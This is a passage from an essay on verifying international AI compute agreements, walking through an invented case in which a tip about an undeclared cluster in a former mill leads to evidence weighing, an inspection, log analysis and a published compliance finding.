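The designs that detect the most activity inside a data center also expose the most information about it, mainly to a rival government. Those that outsiders can check best are weak at detecting small covert sites. A combined system could use confidential intelligence, as in the IAEA model, and shared measurements, as in the test-ban model, with foreign inspectors sent only where this evidence left doubt.

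### From a tip to a published finding

The procedure below illustrates how such a combination could work, though no draft contains all of it. In this example, owners must declare every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents. The technical body holds the full list in confidence, and each government has published a hash of its part.

A resident complains online about a constant hum from a former textile mill. A research group reads the complaint and buys a satellite picture, which shows enough new cooling equipment for about 12 megawatts. If the group published immediately, the owner could truck the servers away, so the group sends the picture to the technical body and says it will publish in 30 days whatever happens.

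The technical body finds that the mill is not on the list. It orders heat images and asks member states what they know, but holds off on asking the host government for an explanation because that would warn the owner too. One country's intelligence agency replies in confidence that a company linked to the mill has received a large shipment of servers.

The technical body can estimate how strong the case is by starting with the odds that such a tip is right and multiplying them by the weight of each new piece of evidence. In an example with invented numbers, one tip in 50 leads to a covert site, so the starting odds are 1 to 49.

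| Evidence | How many times likelier if the site is covert | Chance of a covert site afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The resident's complaint | Starting point | 2% |
| Large cooling units on an unlisted mill | 10 | 17% |
| Steady heat day and night | 3 | 38% |
| A confidential record of servers | 8 | 83% |

The public evidence justified a closer look but not an accusation, and the secret evidence raised the chance above one half. The calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but a bitcoin mine would also have large cooling units and steady heat, so the heat images may add nothing. Without them, the final chance falls to 62 percent. Five cleared reviewers from countries outside the dispute examine the shipping record and agree that it justifies an inspection.

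On day 12 the technical body demands access. As in the MIRI draft, the host has 24 hours to comply, and officials search every vehicle that leaves. Inspectors enter on day 13 and count 1,200 servers with eight H100s each. They read the serial numbers and find that most of the chips were supposed to be in another country.

The cluster of 9,600 chips is an undeclared site regardless of what it was used for. The owner says the chips were used to answer customers' questions for an online shop and a manager forgot to register them. To test this, the inspectors copy the machines' logs to a data center that both sides have verified. A program there finds signs of a training run of about 10^25 FLOP, which the chips could have completed in 24 days at half speed. A run of that size would break the strictest proposed ban but not the most permissive ones. The logs could also be incomplete, because the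 owner controlled the machines until the inspectors arrived.

On day 25 the technical body publishes the facts without waiting for a political decision. It gives the mill's address, the number of chips, the heat images and the estimated size of the training run. It says it also used confidential intelligence but does not describe it. Four reviewers conclude that the government probably knew about the site. The fifth suspects that only the company knew, and the report includes this dissent.

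The governments then vote on the compliance finding and must publish each government's vote. Outsiders can check the cooling units in their own pictures, and the host government cannot produce a sealed entry for the mill. Outsiders cannot check the shipping record, but the case no longer depends on it, because inspectors from several countries have counted the chips.

If the inspectors had found a bitcoin mine, the technical body would publish that as well. Residents and researchers would learn which signs had misled them, and the owner would no longer be under suspicion. Publishing negative results would also be useful when testing verification methods. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for a team that would try to defeat these methods and publish the results, including the failures.

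The host could refuse to open the mill, and if it were the United States or China, nobody could safely force it to. But the refusal would be public and dated. Other governments could treat the refusal itself as a violation, as long as the agreement said so in advance and did not let the accused country veto the penalty.

The two powers might also agree to drop the case, perhaps because each had a site to protect. They could stop the inspection and keep the shipping record secret, but they could not easily stop the research group from publishing its picture on day 30 and asking why a mill with 12 megawatts of cooling was missing from the list. A smaller cluster with ordinary air conditioning would not stand out in such a picture, and the public would probably hear of it only from somebody who had worked there.
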